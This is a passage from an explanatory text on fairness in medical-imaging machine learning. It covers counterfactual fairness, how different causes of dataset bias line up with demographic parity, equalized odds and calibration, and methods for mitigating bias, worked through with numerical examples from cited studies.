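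Jones and colleagues accept that conditional independence tests may be sufficient when only a few causal structures are possible. Researchers might even develop a standard set of metrics and methods for a field where datasets share a common structure and the sources of bias are clear. Jones and colleagues doubt that medical imaging is such a field, because scanners, patient populations, tasks and diagnostic processes vary widely. The argument is therefore limited where outside evidence can identify the causal structure, but the need for such evidence supports the central point that the original records are not enough to identify it.

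Even when a hospital knows all the causes of bias in its data, it still has to decide whom the model should serve. Suppose a survey establishes that 125 ill people in group 1 never reached the clinic. For the patients who currently come, a shadow means a 47% risk of disease, so the unweighted model is correct. For a screening program that reaches everyone in group 1, a shadow means a 67% risk, so the weighted model is correct.

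## Which metric fits which cause of bias?

A hospital that knows how its data became biased may be able to choose a fairness metric to suit the cause. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) matches three causes of bias to three familiar metrics. It does this through another standard, counterfactual fairness, which requires a model to make the same prediction about a person as it would have if that person had belonged to a different group.

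### Counterfactual fairness

The definition comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. For a person in group a with features x, it requires

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction this person would have received as a member of group a′.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate counterfactual fairness with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one group, group 1, also like red cars more but are no more aggressive. With invented numbers, suppose a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they are in group 1. A group 1 driver with a taste of 3 has an aggressiveness of 2, so the same driver would have had a taste of 2 in group 0. An insurer that sets prices by taste alone would have charged this driver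 less in group 0, which violates counterfactual fairness. An insurer that subtracts the extra 1 would charge the same in both groups. It needs to know the driver's group to do this, so removing group membership from a model's inputs can make the model less fair.

More generally, a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that group membership does not affect.

Anthis and Veitch see a similar idea in American law. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a racial disparity in outcomes did not prove discrimination without evidence that race had played a part.

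Counterfactual fairness is hard to test because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. Kusner and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same data, even if researchers can experiment on every variable. Group metrics don't need causal equations, so if one coincided with counterfactual fairness, developers could test for it with ordinary records.

### Three causes and three metrics

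Anthis and Veitch separate the part of the input that group membership affects from the part it does not, X_Z. If the disease looks the same in both groups, X_Z is the signs of disease in a scan. A counterfactually fair model uses only X_Z, so whether it satisfies a given metric depends on the causal paths connecting X_Z, the label Y and the group A. A collider blocks a path unless we condition on it, while any other variable on a path blocks it only if we do.

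Suppose first that doctors label the two groups by different standards. The path is

X_Z ← Z → Y ← A.

The recorded label Y is a collider because both the patient's group and the signs of disease affect it. The signs are otherwise unrelated to group, so a model that uses only the signs flags both groups equally often, which satisfies demographic parity. The model fails equalized odds, which compares patients with the same recorded label, because conditioning on Y links the signs to group. For example, if doctors missed cases in group 1, the patients labeled healthy in that group include ill people with visible signs. The model also fails calibration, because group affects the label directly, whatever the scan shows.

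If selection depends on the label, the path is

X_Z ← Y → S ← A.

For example, people with a disease and wealthier people may both be more likely to have laboratory tests. Every patient in the dataset has S = 1, so the path is open and demographic parity fails. Y lies on the path and is not a collider, so comparing patients with the same label closes the path. Equalized odds therefore holds. Calibration fails because the link from Y to A through S does not pass through X_Z.

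If selection depends on the predictors, the path is

Y ← X_Z → S ← A.

For example, a bank's records may cover only people who chose it partly because of their finances and partly because of their group. The path from label to group now runs through X_Z. Once X_Z is known, the group adds nothing to the prediction of the label, so calibration holds. Anthis and Veitch use "calibration" for the weaker condition defined earlier as sufficiency. Strictly, it holds here only if the score keeps all the relevant information in X_Z. A flag that combines patients with risks of 55% and 95% can still fail this condition if the groups have different mixes of them.

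The running example gives the same results. Suppose again that 20% of each group is ill and that the model flags everyone with a shadow on the scan.

| Records | Flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 24% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Group 1, doctors missed half of the cases | 24% | 80% | 18% | 33% |
| Group 1, 125 of 225 ill people never came | 17% | 80% | 10% | 47% |
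| Group 1, half of the people without a shadow never came | 39% | 89% | 18% | 67% |

The true positive rate also matches when doctors missed cases, but only because they missed them at random. Training with equal opportunity as a constraint under label bias requires other assumptions.

### Accuracy in the unbiased population

Fair models often look less accurate. When Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of American law students, the typical error was 0.873 for a model that used every feature and between 0.918 and 0.929 for the counterfactually fair models. But the researchers believed that race and sex had biased the grades, so a model could lose accuracy by not reproducing that bias.

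Anthis and Veitch compare accuracy in an unbiased target population instead. They prove that when selection depends on the predictors, the best counterfactually fair model for the biased data is also the best possible model for the target. When selection depends on the label, this is true only if the biased data and the target have the same overall base rate. The example of the missing patients does not meet this condition, because the base rate is 15% in the combined records and 20% in the target. The best counterfactually fair model therefore gives a patient with a shadow a 59% risk instead of 67%.

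Anthis and Veitch give no such guarantee for mismeasured labels, because the model learns only from the wrong labels. If doctors missed half of the cases in group 1, the best counterfactually fair model predicts a 50% risk for everyone with a shadow. The predictions are now equal across the groups, but they underestimate the risk in both.

To test the theory, Anthis and Veitch used Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income. They randomly assigned each person to one of two invented groups and set the recorded race to "Other" for 80% of group 1, so that membership left a trace in the data. This dataset was the unbiased target. They then altered group 1 to make three biased versions, one with mismeasured labels (altered with probability 0.8), one with selection on the label (0.5) and one with selection on the predictors (0.8).

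They trained three models on each version. The naive model used the features and the group, and the "unaware" model used only the features. The counterfactually fair model took the naive model f and averaged its predictions for the person as a member of each group:

f_CF(x) = P(A = 0) f(x, 0) + P(A = 1) f(x, 1).

In the missed-diagnosis example, this averages 67% and 33% to give 50%. The next table shows each model's accuracy in the target population, with a model trained directly on the target for comparison.

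| Bias in the training data | Naive | Unaware | Counterfactually fair | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismeasured labels | 80.3% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on label | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

With mismeasured labels, the counterfactually fair model recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy the naive model had lost. Correct labels would have helped much more. On the biased data, the naive model scored 82.8% and the counterfactually fair model 77.0%. A developer who tested on records with the same bias would have chosen the naive model, which did worst in the target population.

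Selection on the predictors made almost no difference, because group membership adds no information once the features are known. This kind of selection doesn't count as dataset bias under the condition Jones and colleagues use.

Anthis and Veitch also measured how far the counterfactually fair model was from satisfying each metric. The gaps between groups, in percentage points, were:

| Bias in the training data | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
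|---|---|---|---|
| Mismeasured labels | 0.05 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

Each time, the model nearly satisfied the matching metric and missed the others by a wide margin. A developer who checked calibration against the mismeasured labels would have seen an 82-point gap in a counterfactually fair model, and closing it would have required training the model to reproduce the labeling error.

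Anthis and Veitch's experiment supports the mathematics but not the assumptions behind it. They assigned the groups at random and added one known bias at a time, and few hospitals have data like that.

### What the correspondences assume

The link between group and label must be "purely spurious", which Anthis and Veitch define as

P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X_Z, A).

The theory applies only if the rest of the scan doesn't help predict the label once the group and the unaffected part of the scan are known. This rules out signs of disease that group membership affects, so the theory doesn't cover presentation disparities. It also doesn't cover real differences in prevalence, because a group with more disease also has more signs of it.

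The results also depend on faithfulness, the assumption that no two causal effects cancel exactly. Without it, a model can satisfy the matching metric and still be unfair. Suppose doctors missed cases in group 1, and a model flags everyone with a shadow in group 0 but a random 24% of people in group 1. The model satisfies demographic parity because it flags 24% of each group, but many patients would have received a different result if they had been in the other group.

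Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent. Silva (2024), a coauthor of the original definition of counterfactual fairness, rejected this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva considers a model that scores people by their position within their own group. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But whether someone near the top of group 0 would also have been near the top of group 1, as counterfactual fairness requires, depends on how a person's measurements in the actual and counterfactual worlds are related. No data can show this because each person lives in only one of those worlds.

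Silva accepts that demographic parity can imply counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions, and faithfulness is one such assumption. He suggests reading Anthis and Veitch's paper critically for gaps but does not say it has any. Faithfulness is most doubtful when developers adjust a model until it passes the metric, because the adjustment can create the cancellation that faithfulness rules out. If the causal diagram is right, a model that fails the matching metric is not counterfactually fair, but passing is weaker evidence that a model is counterfactually fair, especially after such an adjustment.

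Anthis and Veitch also assume that nothing affects both group membership and the other variables. They consider this reasonable because other variables in a model rarely cause someone's race or sex. The assumption is less safe in medicine, where ancestry, for example, influences both self-reported race and the risk of some inherited diseases.

Finally, the counterfactual must be well defined. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court has judged likely to reoffend. If Bob had been White, would he have had White parents, and would they have raised him in the same neighborhood, with the same schooling and income? Anthis and Veitch do not try to answer these questions. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, also stress that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness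 to the real one.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" can be shorthand for more specific changes, some of which researchers can test, for instance by randomizing the names on job applications. For a chest scan, changing a patient's race might mean changing their body composition, their hospital's scanner or their lifelong access to care. Of these, only access to care would be likely to change how advanced the disease is, so the choice of which change to consider determines which parts of the scan a fair model may use.

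### When part of the difference is real

Counterfactual fairness can be the wrong goal if group membership affects the disease. A model that was counterfactually fair with respect to age would have to predict the same risk of Alzheimer's disease for an 80-year-old as it would if she were 50.

Kusner and colleagues accept a similar consequence in lending. If prejudice makes members of one group more likely to default, even a perfect prediction of default violates their standard, because the disadvantage is outside the borrower's control. Silva considers the objection that the risk is real, so a loan that ends in default may not help the borrower. He suggests screening out extreme cases with ordinary predictions and using public or charitable funds to share the cost of failure. Such a compromise is harder in diagnosis, because a patient whose risk really is higher needs the higher estimate.

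The difference between groups may also be partly real and partly an error, as in the earlier case where 150 of 1,000 people in group 1 were ill and doctors missed 50 of them. The model that flags everyone with a shadow then has these results on the records:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24% | 20.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 14% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 39% |

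The model treats the same signs the same way in both groups, yet it violates demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. None of the three metrics fits this mixture of causes. Anthis and Veitch leave cases beyond the purely spurious link to future work.

One alternative is a path-specific version of counterfactual fairness, which blocks only the unfair pathways. In the version of the Berkeley example discussed earlier, the choice of department produces the whole gap in admissions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in a setting like this without confounding, ordinary counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, so the gap violates both. A path-specific version can accept the gap if the pathway through the choice of department is fair.

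### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, classify metrics by how they treat bias already in the labels. A metric is bias-preserving if a perfect classifier, one that reproduces every recorded label, always satisfies it. Otherwise it is bias-transforming.

Suppose again that doctors missed half of the 200 cases in group 1. A classifier that matches the records perfectly flags 20% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, so it misses the same 100 ill people the doctors missed. Measured against the records, its true positive rate and positive predictive value are 100% in both groups, and its false positive rate is zero. Of the metrics in the running example, only demographic parity shows a difference between the groups.

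Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of 20 metrics from a 2018 review as bias-preserving, including equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration. Equalized odds and calibration both use the labels as the standard for judging predictions. The impossibility theorems don't apply when prediction is perfect, so on this view the two metrics conflict only over how to distribute errors.

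Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are bias-transforming, meaning that a perfect classifier is not guaranteed to satisfy them. For example, a perfect classifier is counterfactually fair only if group membership has no effect on the labels. Counterfactual fairness is therefore bias-transforming even though it can coincide with equalized odds, a bias-preserving metric, when selection depends on the label.

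Wachter and colleagues read European non-discrimination law as aiming to reduce existing inequality as well as to prevent new discrimination. One of their examples is an algorithm that predicted exam grades in England in 2020 and marked down strong students at schools where earlier students had done badly. They recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about individuals and warn that developers who use bias-preserving ones may have to justify the resulting disparities in court. They acknowledge that bias-transforming metrics can also do harm. For instance, enforcing demographic parity in lending could lead lenders to give loans to people who cannot repay them.

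Bias-preserving metrics are also harder to monitor once a model is in use. A bank does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a hospital that orders biopsies only for flagged patients does not learn how many of the others were ill.

Jones and colleagues choose a metric based on whether the pathway from group to label is fair. If it is, future patients should resemble those in the training data, and bias-preserving metrics such as equal opportunity are suitable. If the pathway is unfair, good performance on the training data may be misleading. In that case, they recommend making the model as accurate as possible for each group while monitoring bias-transforming metrics such as demographic parity. On this view, metrics often conflict because each assumes a different unbiased dataset. Presentation disparities complicate the rule because the disease may be harder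 to detect in one group even with the best possible model.

When ill patients are missing from the data, the right metric depends on whether developers measure it on the whole population or only on the patients in the data. The advice of Jones and colleagues seems to clash with Anthis and Veitch's result here, because the pathway is unfair, which points to demographic parity, but selection depends on the label, which points to equalized odds. Among all 1,125 people in group 1, the model that flags everyone with a shadow flags 270, or 24%, the same share as in group 0. Among the 1,000 who reached the clinic, it flags 17%. To enforce demographic parity on the clinic's records, developers would have to flag 70 more people in group 1, none of whom has a shadow and whose average risk of disease is 2.4%.

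## Which mitigation method fits which cause of bias?

A fairness metric can also serve as a training constraint. Developers then look for the model that makes the fewest errors on the training records while satisfying the metric. The constraint can't improve the model's accuracy if the records are accurate, but it can make the model more accurate for real patients if the records are biased. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that this works for some combinations of bias and constraint but not others.

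### How equal opportunity can undo bias

Blum and Stangl write about hiring and lending, but the mathematics applies equally to diagnosis. Suppose the best possible classifier flags every patient whose scan suggests disease. Scans leave some doubt, so a share η of the patients it flags are healthy, and the same share of those it doesn't flag are ill. The records for group 0 are accurate. In group 1, each ill patient enters the dataset with probability β, and doctors mislabel each of those patients as healthy with probability ν.

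In an example with 1,000 people, 200 are in group 1, half of each group is above the boundary, and η = 0.3. All labels are correct (ν = 0), but only a third of the ill people in group 1 enter the dataset (β = 1/3).

| Group 1 | Ill | Healthy | Ill, in dataset | Healthy, in dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the boundary | 70 | 30 | 23 | 30 |
| Below the boundary | 30 | 70 | 10 | 70 |

On these records, the best classifier makes 40 errors in group 1 (30 false alarms and 10 missed patients), while a classifier that flags nobody in group 1 makes 33. Ordinary training (ERM) therefore produces a model that flags nobody in group 1, as long as the model can tell the groups apart. With η = 0.3, this happens whenever β is below 3/7, because healthy people then outnumber ill people in the dataset even above the boundary.

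Equal opportunity prevents this by requiring the model to catch the same share of recorded ill patients in both groups. A model that flags nobody in group 1 must then flag nobody in group 0 either, which is expensive:

| Classifier | Errors, group 0 | Errors, group 1 | Total | True positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 240 | 40 | 280 | 70% and 70% |
| Flags nobody in group 1 | 240 | 33 | 273 | 70% and 0% |
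| Flags nobody at all | 400 | 33 | 433 | 0% and 0% |

The best classifier satisfies the constraint because ill patients were dropped from the data at random. Of the 33 ill patients who remain, 23 are above the boundary, the same proportion as before the others were dropped.

If no healthy patients are missing, training with equal opportunity recovers the best classifier when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

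where r is group 1's share of the population. The first term is the cost of flagging nobody in group 0. The second is the cost in group 1, which can be negative. In the example the total is 0.31, and the method would still work if group 1 made up as much as 85% of the population. If η were 0.45, the limit would be about 27%. When healthy patients are missing too, a second, similar condition ensures that the model does not flag everyone.

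In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the result to models that leave uncertain cases to a human, provided the best such model satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides.

### Missing patients and wrong labels

The next table shows which methods can recover the best classifier. It follows Blum and Stangl, except that the entry for demographic parity with mislabeled patients comes from Sharma and Deshpande.

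| Method | Ill patients missing | Ill patients mislabeled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the conditions above | Yes, under the conditions above | Yes, under the conditions above |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under the same conditions | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes, under the same conditions | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose everyone in group 1 is in the dataset, but doctors have labeled half of the ill people healthy (β = 1, ν = 1/2). Then 35 of the 100 people above the boundary are labeled ill, as are 15 of the 100 below it. The best classifier still flags 35 of the 50 people labeled ill (70%), so it satisfies equal opportunity. But it violates equalized odds, because it also flags 65 of the 150 people labeled healthy, an apparent false positive rate of 43%, compared with 30% in group 0.

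Demographic parity allows the best classifier here because wrong labels change neither the scans nor who is in the dataset, so that classifier still flags half of each group. Sharma and Deshpande prove that when mislabeling is the only bias, demographic parity works under exactly the same condition as equal opportunity. This is consistent with earlier work by Anthis and Veitch, who matched demographic parity to mismeasured labels.

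Blum and Stangl call demographic parity inadequate for mislabeling too, but their worked counterexample involves missing patients, a case where the objection is correct. When two thirds of group 1's ill people are missing, the best classifier flags 53 of the 133 people who remain, or 40%, compared with 50% of group 0. To satisfy demographic parity, the model would flag about 13 more people in group 1, all below the boundary. The two results are compatible because one concerns labels and the other concerns who enters the dataset.

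Reweighting gives the recorded ill patients in group 1 enough weight to match group 0's base rate, which is a weight of 3 in both examples. If ill patients are missing from the data, this restores the original proportions exactly. If they are mislabeled as healthy, the model flags the right people but estimates their risks incorrectly. Above the boundary, the weighted records imply a 62% risk of disease instead of 70%, which matters if anyone uses the risk score as well as the flag.

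Reweighting can fail when the two biases occur together. Suppose the scans show clearly who is ill, and 60 of 240 people in group 1 are ill, the same proportion as in group 0. Two thirds of the healthy people are missing from the dataset, and doctors have mislabeled half of the ill people as healthy. The dataset has 120 people from group 1, 30 of them labeled ill. That is still 25%, as in group 0, so reweighting changes nothing. But of the 60 people who are ill, 30 are labeled ill and 30 healthy, so a model that flags all 60 makes as many errors against the labels as one that flags none. With slightly more mislabeling, the model would flag no one in the group.

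### When base rates really differ

Blum and Stangl avoid the impossibility theorems by assuming that the two groups have the same true base rate. Without this assumption, enforcing equal opportunity can make a model trained on perfect data worse.

Suppose all 1,000 people are in the dataset with correct labels, but only a quarter of group 1 is above the boundary. Its base rate is 40%, compared with 50% in group 0. The best classifier flags 50 people in group 1 and catches 35 of the 80 who are ill, or 44%, while it catches 70% in group 0. This violates equal opportunity. Satisfying the constraint with the fewest added errors requires flagging another 70 people in group 1, of whom 49 are healthy. The model then flags 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, even though group 1 is healthier.

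The rarer-disease and missing-patients worlds discussed earlier have identical records. With ordinary training, a model that flags patients whose recorded risk is above 50% flags nobody in group 1. Requiring equal opportunity makes the model flag every group 1 patient with a shadow. Flagging them is right if ill patients are missing, but it makes the model less accurate if the disease is rarer.

In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested the theory with simulated data. Their tool adds a known bias to clean training data, applies a mitigation method and tests the resulting model on data without the bias. They removed positive examples from a group that made up 20% of the population, trained a simple model with an equalized odds constraint and measured how often its predictions matched the best classifier's.

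When the base rates were equal, the method worked, but it needed a lot of data. Average agreement was 84% with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, ordinary training did better than the constraint if no more than 20% of the smaller group's positive examples were missing. A hospital with a small dataset and a mild bias might therefore do better without the constraint.

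When the best classifier flagged 80% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one, agreement in the smaller group fell to 42%, worse than tossing a coin. Training with the constraint used 30,000 examples in this test, so a lack of data does not explain the failure.

### When mislabeling is not random

Blum and Stangl also assume that doctors are equally likely to miss any ill patient in group 1. In practice, doctors may miss mild cases more often than severe ones.

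Suppose each group has 100 ill people and doctors have missed the 50 mildest cases in group 1. A classifier that finds the 70 most severe cases in each group treats the groups equally. Measured against the recorded diagnoses, however, it appears to find 70% of ill people in group 0 and 100% in group 1. If equal opportunity were enforced by lowering group 1's apparent rate to 70%, the model would find only 35 of that group's 100 ill people, making the underdiagnosis worse.

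Experiments in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* used similar mislabeling. In a simulated lending dataset, the researchers lowered the recorded repayment scores of one group by a fixed amount, so only people just above the cutoff received the wrong label. They then adjusted the model's decision thresholds to satisfy various fairness criteria and checked the results against the true outcomes.

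Equalizing true positive rates did not repair the bias, because the rates were calculated from incorrect labels. Demographic parity did repair it, as did leaving group membership out of the model. Leaving out group membership worked because the remaining features contained no information about the group. Both methods also worked because the bias had a simple form. According to the paper, group-specific thresholds would work less well if mislabeling also depended on other characteristics.

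This kind of error is called measurement bias. It differs from historical bias, where past disadvantage has created a real difference between the groups. With historical bias, demographic parity made the model less accurate as that difference grew. Equalizing true positive rates did not reduce overall accuracy, but it widened the gap in positive predictive value. The recorded gap between groups can look much the same under both kinds of bias, but demographic parity restores accuracy only when the cause is measurement bias.

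Measurement bias in a feature can be a reason to keep group membership in the model. In a simulated college admissions dataset, test scores understated the ability of one group. A model given each applicant's group could correct for this with only a slight loss of accuracy. Removing group membership made the model less accurate and created gaps on every fairness metric in the study.

### Resampling

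Resampling repeats some records or drops others until the dataset has the desired proportions. On average it has the same effect as reweighting. It can correct a prevalence disparity caused by selection, but only if the recorded patients resemble the missing ones.

If every ill patient in a clinic's data has a shadow on their scan, resampling by repeating those records cannot teach a model to recognize illness without a shadow. It may even strengthen the false association between a clear scan and the absence of disease. Resampling also magnifies chance features of the data. If five patients have to stand in for 50, an unusual scanner artifact in one of them appears ten times. Like reweighting, resampling does harm if the original difference in prevalence was real.

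When a group is small but otherwise representative, the problem is a lack of information, and repeating its records doesn't add any. The group's base rate needs no correction. Akpinar and colleagues simulated this situation by randomly deleting members of the smaller group, regardless of label. With 99% of the group deleted, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only 69% of the group's test cases.

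### Relabeling

Relabeling replaces doubtful labels with labels from a new expert reading or a definitive test. It corrects annotation disparities directly and does not require equal base rates across groups. However, the new labels must be more accurate than the old ones in both groups. If a second doctor misses the same mild cases as the first, the dataset will look more trustworthy even though its labels are no more accurate.

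Hospitals may want to recheck only the most suspicious labels because expert time is expensive. Parikh and colleagues developed a way to find such labels in segmentation, where the labels are outlines. Their method trains models on part of the dataset, uses them to predict the outlines in the rest, and looks for pixels where a confident prediction disagrees with the label.

They tested it on 30,000 photographs of faces, shrinking the outlines in some of the women's images. The estimated error rate for women was 3.1% with no altered images, 9.3% with a quarter altered and 15.0% with half altered. For men it stayed around 3%. The check is least reliable when the bias affects all of a group's images. When the researchers altered every woman's outline, the signal weakened because the models had learned to treat the wrong outlines as normal. Disagreement can also mean that one group's images are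 harder to outline, so an expert should review the suspicious cases before anyone changes them.

### Correcting for label errors without new labels

Some methods try to correct the effect of label errors during training. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2020) assume that someone who intends to be accurate, but may be biased against certain groups, has overwritten a set of unbiased labels. Under their model, reweighting the records can correct the bias without changing any labels.

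The method avoids relabeling but requires an assumption about how the labels went wrong. If that assumption is incorrect, the method can introduce new errors. Parikh and colleagues group it with methods that work only if the bias is known.

When the amount of mislabeling is uncertain, developers can calculate how much would change their conclusions. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) develops this kind of sensitivity analysis for calibration, predictive parity and error rates. In the running example, the positive predictive value is 67% in group 0 and 47% in group 1. If the labels for group 0 are correct, the gap would disappear if 33 of the 90 people counted as false alarms in group 1 were really ill. Doctors can then judge whether they could have missed that many cases. The analysis shows whether the labels are worth checking, but it doesn't correct them.

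### Collecting new data

Collecting new data can fix problems that no adjustment to the old records can fix, but only if the collection process changes. If ill people in group 1 never reach the clinic, researchers have to find them somewhere else. If doctors use different diagnostic standards for the two groups, recruiting more patients will produce more labels with the same bias.

New data are especially important for presentation disparities. In the earlier example, the shadow appears in 80% of ill people in group 0 but only 40% in group 1, so a model that flags every shadow detects 160 of the 200 ill people in group 0 and 80 of the 200 in group 1.

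An equal opportunity constraint would not make the shadows in group 1 clearer. To catch 80 more ill people there, the model would have to flag 560 people with no shadow, 480 of them healthy. Ignoring half of the shadows in group 0 produces fewer errors overall, so a model trained with the constraint would do that instead. The true positive rate would be 40% in both groups, but the model would miss 80 more patients in group 0 and no one in group 1 would benefit, a result researchers call leveling down.

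The right kind of new data depends on why the disease looks different. If the signs in group 1 are different but equally clear, more scans from that group may be enough for a model to learn them. If the signs are fainter, the hospital may need a better scanner or another test. Akpinar and colleagues found a similar limit when they erased one of three features for everyone in the smaller group. Even with 30,000 training examples, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only 64% of that group's test cases.

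### A test of standard methods on biased outlines

Parikh and colleagues also compared methods for mitigating label bias in segmentation. In one test, they shrank the outlines for half of the women in the face dataset. In another, they used images of skin lesions that had each been outlined by several annotators. For half of the images of darker skin, they chose outlines by annotators who tended to draw loosely.

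The next table shows the overlap between the predicted and reference outlines, and the gap between groups in percentage points. The fairness penalties discourage gaps during training. The noise-robust method reduces the influence of labels that seem wrong, and adversarial training is meant to remove group information from the features.

| Method | Faces: average overlap | Faces: gap | Skin lesions: average overlap | Skin lesions: gap |
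|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1% | 5.5 | 81.7% | 19.6 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 93.0% | 5.7 | 79.8% | 13.9 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 93.0% | 5.6 | 79.6% | 13.6 |
| Adversarial training | 92.4% | 6.7 | 80.3% | 13.9 |
| Noise-robust training | 92.3% | 6.6 | 80.0% | 14.6 |
| Modeling each group's labeling style | 96.8% | 0.5 | 85.8% | 6.7 |

The standard methods did not narrow the gap on the faces. They narrowed it by about a quarter to a third on the skin lesions, but average overlap fell, which means the outlines for lighter skin got worse.

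The noise-robust method assumes that label errors are scattered at random, but these errors all affected one group in the same way. The demographic parity penalty compared the average predicted size of the outlined area between men and women. Their faces can really differ in size, so equal averages don't guarantee correct outlines. The equalized odds penalty compared predictions with the biased labels.

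Parikh and colleagues designed the last method in the table, which trains a model to represent each group's labeling style separately. The model then predicts every outline in the style of the group with the better labels. When the researchers shrank the outlines of all the women, the method reduced the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points.

Like Blum and Stangl's approach, the method uses one group's reliable labels to correct the other's, so someone has to know which labels are reliable. An automatic version chooses the group whose labels the model fits more easily early in training. It chose correctly in these tests, but on the faces with half of the women's outlines altered, it reduced the gap only to 4.2 points. It might choose the wrong group in other datasets, where a group could be easier to fit because its images are simpler. If both groups have biased labels, the method can reproduce the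 bias of whichever group it chooses.

Measuring success against the original labels would also have been misleading. When the researchers increased the share of altered women's outlines from 50% to 75%, the gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against those labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct outlines.

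## Does hiding group membership from a model make it fairer?

Leaving race or sex out of a model's inputs does not hide a patient's group, because the scan itself can reveal it. Fair representation learning tries to remove this information from the features, the numbers a model computes from each scan before it makes a prediction. Without that information, the model seems unable to treat the groups differently. The adversarial training that Parikh and colleagues tried on biased outlines, with mixed results, is one method of fair representation learning.

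### How adversarial training hides the group

Zemel and colleagues introduced fair representation learning in 2013. They wanted to discard anything that identifies a person's group while keeping as much other information as possible.

In adversarial training, as described earlier, a feature extractor supplies two branches, one that predicts the disease and one that predicts the group. Training alternates between two steps. The group branch learns to identify the group from the current features. The extractor and the disease branch then adjust to minimize

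disease error − λ × group error,

where λ sets the importance of hiding the group. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training (ERM). With a large λ, the extractor will sacrifice accuracy on the disease to confuse the group branch. The method has worked if the group branch can do no better than always guessing the larger group. Even then, a more powerful classifier might find information that this branch missed.

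If features reveal nothing about the group, any rule based on them flags both groups equally often, which is demographic parity. A conditional version hides the group only among patients with the same label, which corresponds to equalized odds. Disentanglement methods instead split the features into one part for the disease and one for the group, and penalize any overlap between them.

### Why removal fails on data with the same bias

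In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones and colleagues define two goals for removal using mutual information, I(U; V), which is zero if knowing U tells us nothing about V. R stands for a model's features.

- **Effectiveness:** in the training data, ordinary features contain information about the group and fair features contain none, so I(A; R_ERM) > I(A; R_fair) = 0.
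- **Harmlessness:** in the test data, fair features contain as much information about the label as the whole scan, so I(Y; R_fair) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A).

They prove that removal cannot achieve both if the training and test data have the same distribution. The proof has five steps:

1. Features with no information about the group cannot depend on its traces in the scan, X_A. Fair features therefore depend only on the signs of disease, X_Z.
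2. Ordinary training uses whatever helps to predict the label and ignores the rest. It uses X_A only if X_A helps to predict Y once X_Z is known, which is the definition of a biased dataset.
3. Removal is effective only if ordinary training would have used X_A. Effectiveness therefore requires biased training data.
4. The scan's information about the label has two parts: I(Y; X_Z, X_A) = I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z). Fair features come from X_Z alone, so they contain at most the first part. They can match the whole scan only if the second part is zero. Harmlessness therefore requires unbiased test data.
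5. If the two datasets have the same distribution, it would have to be both biased and unbiased, which is impossible.

The result applies to any type of model and any of the three disparities. It does not say how much accuracy removal will cost.

"Harmless" here refers to predicting the recorded label, which may be wrong. Suppose group 0 has 2,000 patients, group 1 has 1,000, and doctors missed half of the cases in group 1. A model that can identify the group estimates a risk of 67% for patients with a shadow in group 0 and 33% for those in group 1. With a threshold of 50%, it flags nobody in group 1. A model that uses only the shadow estimates a risk of 56% for every patient who has one, so it flags all of them in both groups.

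| Errors among 1,000 patients in group 1 | Against the records | Against the true condition |
|---|---|---|
| Model that can identify the group | 100 | 200 |
| Model that sees only the shadow | 180 | 120 |

Hiding the group is better for these patients, but it would appear harmful in a test on held-out records. Developers who believe their records are biased therefore cannot use such a test to show that hiding the group works.

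If the disease really is rarer in group 1, hiding group membership removes useful information. With groups of equal size, a model given only the shadow assigns everyone who has one a 59% risk, which is too low for group 0 (actual risk 67%) and too high for group 1 (47%). *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can create new bias, and this is one way it can happen.

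### What the proof assumes

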